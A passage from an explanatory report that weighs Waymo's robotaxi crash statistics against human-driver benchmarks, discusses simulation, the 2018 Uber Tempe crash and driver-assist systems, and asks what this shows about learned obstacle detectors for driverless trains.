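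The main independent check is *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) from the US insurers' institute, IIHS. It compared 64 Waymo crashes in 50 million miles with about 900,000 human crash involvements in 222 billion miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of 25.3 million miles found far fewer insurance claims for Waymo than for people driving the latest cars with modern driver assistance.

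| Waymo miles | Analysts | Outcome | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million, to October 2023 | Waymo | Injury crashes | 85% |
| 25.3 million | Swiss Re with Waymo | Bodily-injury claims | 92%; 90% against the latest cars |
| 50 million, to December 2024 | IIHS | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% (60–75%) |
| 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Waymo | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% (87–99%) |
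| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Waymo | Injury crashes | 82% (79–85%) |
| 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Waymo | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% (85–99%) |

The last two intervals are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. These imply that Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious ones where human drivers would have had 58. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty in the human figures.

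The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

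Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the remaining crashes, usually with Waymo's car in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of running into another vehicle was 91% below the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. Waymo had one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to show whether it is safer than human drivers for either group. Its crash rate with cyclists could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high.

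These results don't extend to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco with a benchmark of human ride-hail drivers, using at most about a million driverless miles per company. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the benchmark, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often.

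### How much depends on the human benchmark?

Operators of automated cars in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Until June 2025 they had to report practically any contact, however slight. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. By contrast, crashes of human-driven cars enter the statistics only if the police record them.

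To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them. Their counts show how much this judgement matters for Waymo's driverless cars:

| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Against the human rate of 4.06 |
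|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The top row is clearly unfair to Waymo because it counts even scratches for Waymo but only police-reported crashes for human drivers. The published result leans the other way, because it includes the doubtful cases and doesn't adjust for crashes that people hide from the police.

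Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are a useful cross-check because Waymo compares them without any correction, and the reduction there is also 82%.

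A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing the fleet with the lower figure would make its relative risk look about 70% higher.

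The choice of area matters even more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. Waymo takes local data, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and corrects for unreported crashes. The IIHS study covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and makes neither adjustment. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90% below the first benchmark, and its rate in the IIHS study is 76% below the second. Both are large reductions, but a detector only slightly better than people could pass against one benchmark and fail against the other.

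Neither analysis could compare crash rates at the same time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual totals. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but the data don't show whether Waymo does worse at night or drives more then. Both analyses exclude motorways from the human data, and Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall.

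Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because there are fewer people to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved a car with nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all operators. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% caused an injury, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Among driverless cars with someone on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it doesn't come from the detector, and a train full of passengers would not have it.

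Operators write their own crash reports, and their descriptions can influence anyone who relies on them. Jang had a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only 7 of these. Jang therefore based the main result on the contact points. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, automated cars struck the other vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

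### Changing software and rare deaths

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. About 79% of the miles date from after January 2025, so the figures mostly describe recent versions, but one bad update could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the newest version has driven 10 million miles and causes injury crashes at twice Waymo's usual rate. That would add about seven crashes to the 183 and lower the overall reduction only from 82.1% to 81.5%.

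Comparisons between years rely on small numbers of crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The drop could be chance, since there were only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and the mix of cities also changed.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the human rate in the IIHS data, a fleet would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number rises to about six. Even a record of no fatal crashes over that distance would show only that the fleet's rate was at most half the human rate. Waymo's mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that the RAND method requires, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths and the software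 doesn't change.

For the same reason, Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries. The 95% reduction in that category is based on three crashes, and cases for which Waymo could not obtain a police report in time remain unclassified. But even nine such crashes instead of three would be 84% below the benchmark.

### The attentive model driver

These comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues accept this as one legitimate benchmark but say that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless fleet safe. Waymo has long used a stricter standard alongside it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects a comparison with drivers only at their worst and proposes a nominally safe driver as the benchmark.

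The current version is a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state, so analysts cannot calculate a crash rate for them. They have to use simulation, which in general works like this:

1. Analysts take a recorded or reconstructed conflict, such as a car pulling out of a side street.
2. They put the model driver in the approaching car and calculate when it would respond, how it would brake or steer, and whether it would still crash.
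3. They run the automated system through the same conflict.
4. They compare the number of collisions and the impact speeds over many conflicts.

For example, the model driver in UN Regulation 157, described earlier, needs about 42 m to stop from 60 km/h. If another car suddenly blocks the lane 35 m ahead, the model driver hits it. A system that brakes the same way but starts half a second sooner needs about 8 m less and stops just short of the car.

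Simulation has clear advantages over counting crashes. Both drivers face the same encounter, testers can run a new software version through the whole set overnight, and the results don't depend on what people told the police. But it shows only how two drivers would handle a chosen list of conflicts, whereas crash counts show what happened to everyone on the road, including effects that nobody modelled.

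A simulation's starting point can determine its result. In the Santa Monica case described earlier, a careful professional would have slowed down before the child appeared. A simulation that starts when the child steps out, with the model driver at the robotaxi's speed, leaves out that precaution. Some simulators also leave out perception by sending the driving software a correct list of nearby objects instead of camera and lidar data. Such a test measures how well the system brakes once it knows the child is there, but not whether its sensors would have detected the child in time.

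### How much of the credit belongs to perception?

A low crash rate is evidence of how safely the whole vehicle drives. In a company post, Waymo attributes the drop in intersection crashes largely to its system's ability to detect and respond to vehicles running a red light. That explanation is plausible, but it comes from the system's maker and doesn't separate detection from response.

Suppose a robotaxi misses twice as large a share of pedestrians as a human driver does, but drives slowly and yields early, so that it gets into dangerous situations only a quarter as often. It would hit half as many people even though its detector is worse than the human. Detailed maps can also help by showing where to expect crossings and traffic lights. Waymo's cars can also request help from people in a remote centre, and Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal data do not distinguish remote advice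 from remote driving.

Jang's data contain a hint of cautious driving by automated cars. In same-direction sideswipes between an automated car and another vehicle, the automated car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human drivers. Poor obstacle detection rarely causes a crash when the car is stationary.

Waymo had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, or one in about 39 million miles. Even if the detector missed the pedestrian in all seven, misses that led to injury were very rare. Their rate per encounter is unknown, because nobody has published how many pedestrians the cars had to detect to avoid hitting them.

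These figures are therefore only limited evidence that a learned detector would be safe on a railway. They show that a vehicle relying on learned perception can have far fewer crashes than human drivers in a demanding environment. But a car at city speed can stop within a few dozen metres or steer around an obstacle, while the commuter train cannot steer and has to detect an obstacle 490 m away.

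### Seen for 5.6 seconds and still hit

An older crash shows that perception can fail even when the sensors work. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that the car had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop.

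The software classified the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it predicted her path without using her earlier movements, so it did not detect in time that she was walking into the car's path. The developers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. A safety driver sat at the wheel but was not watching the road.

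A crash table would list this crash as one pedestrian death. Readers could not tell from that entry whether the camera failed to see her, the system misclassified her, its prediction was wrong or it braked too late, and each fault would need a different remedy. A simple detection score would also have been misleading, because the system had reported an object at her position for several seconds.

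A train that brakes for anything in its path could ignore the label, but it would still have to predict early that a person walking towards the track will be on the rails when the train arrives.

A single crash like this can also outweigh a good average safety record. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. The first was this one, and in the second a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

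### Detectors that assist a driver

Far more vehicles use cameras and radar to help a driver than to replace one. The best-measured example is automatic emergency braking, which reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% in the IIHS results quoted earlier.

That figure covers only crashes that drivers would otherwise have had. It doesn't cover the many pedestrians whom drivers avoid without help, and a system working alone would have to detect those too. Suppose a driver misses one obstacle in 100, and an assistant misses half of all obstacles, independently of the driver. Adding the assistant halves the number of misses, to one in 200, but the assistant alone would miss fifty times as many obstacles as the driver.

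Designers also choose different settings for an assistant. Because the driver remains responsible, the system can leave doubtful objects unreported and act only at the last moment, which avoids false alarms. A detector with sole responsibility has to report doubtful objects too, and on a train it has to do so while they are still several hundred metres away.

The benefit can shrink if drivers rely on the help. In the example, a driver who becomes less attentive and misses two obstacles in 100 loses the whole gain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns of this in systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises, because monotony makes drivers less attentive and many trust the technology too much. The safety record of such a system therefore reflects the driver and the system together.

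Suppliers offer similar assistance for rail vehicles. The Belgian company OTIV is working with Deutsche Bahn on systems that range from collision warning to full automation, according to *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA*, an AFP report published by Boursorama. Trams or shunting engines fitted with a warning system could record real obstacles in service. To use these recordings as evidence that the detector could replace the driver, a railway would have to log what the detector reported before the driver reacted, not just count the accidents that the two avoided together.

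### Railways in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and their partners publicly demonstrated the AutomatedTrain, Germany's most prominent attempt at full automation. It is the Mireo described in the first section, which ran from depot to station without a driver. heise online's *Projekt Automated Train demonstriert automatischen Zugverkehr* (2026) reports that the train also prepared itself for service.

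The train combines a digital map and precise positioning with several kinds of sensor. finanzen.at's *Automated Train* (2026), a short notice on an investors' website, lists radar, cameras and lidar, and reports that the demonstration included obstacles placed in the train's way. According to Mediafax, a central control unit monitors the train's movement and is designed to bring it to a safe state if something fails. Siemens' head of rail infrastructure, Marc Ludwig, said the project proved that fully automated operation on open railways is feasible.

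That is the maker's assessment, and the demonstration was easier than passenger service on a main line. According to AFP, the train runs at no more than 40 km/h on its way to the station. With the brake figures used earlier, the commuter train needs a little under 100 m to stop from that speed, including two seconds to react, about a fifth of the distance it needs from 100 km/h. The press reports do not give the number of obstacles the train met, the distance at which it detected them or how often it stopped without cause. Stopping for a few staged obstacles shows that the chain from sensor to brake works, but it is weak evidence against a miss rate of 1%.

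A run from depot to station is still a sensible place to begin, because the train moves slowly and usually carries no passengers. Automating it would save drivers' time, and the railway could record encounters with obstacles under real conditions before asking for permission to run faster.

No railway appears to have approved a learned detector to take sole responsibility for detecting obstacles on an open main line. According to Mediafax, the AutomatedTrain's results are meant to inform standards first and authorisation afterwards. OTIV's head, Sam de Smet, told AFP that an enormous amount of work remains on authorisations and rule changes. He has a commercial interest in simpler rules, but his description fits the gaps in the standards described earlier.

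AFP also mentions a Chinese high-speed line where trains have run autonomously at up to 350 km/h since 2019. This is not a counterexample, because a train braking at 0.7 m/s² from that speed needs almost 7 km to stop, which is farther than any camera on the front could see. The line has to keep obstacles off the track by other means.

Even if a detector were approved, most German lines would not get driverless trains soon, because the AutomatedTrain relies on ETCS signalling. The rail association Allianz pro Schiene told AFP that less than 2% of the German network had ETCS in 2025, compared with a European average of 9%.
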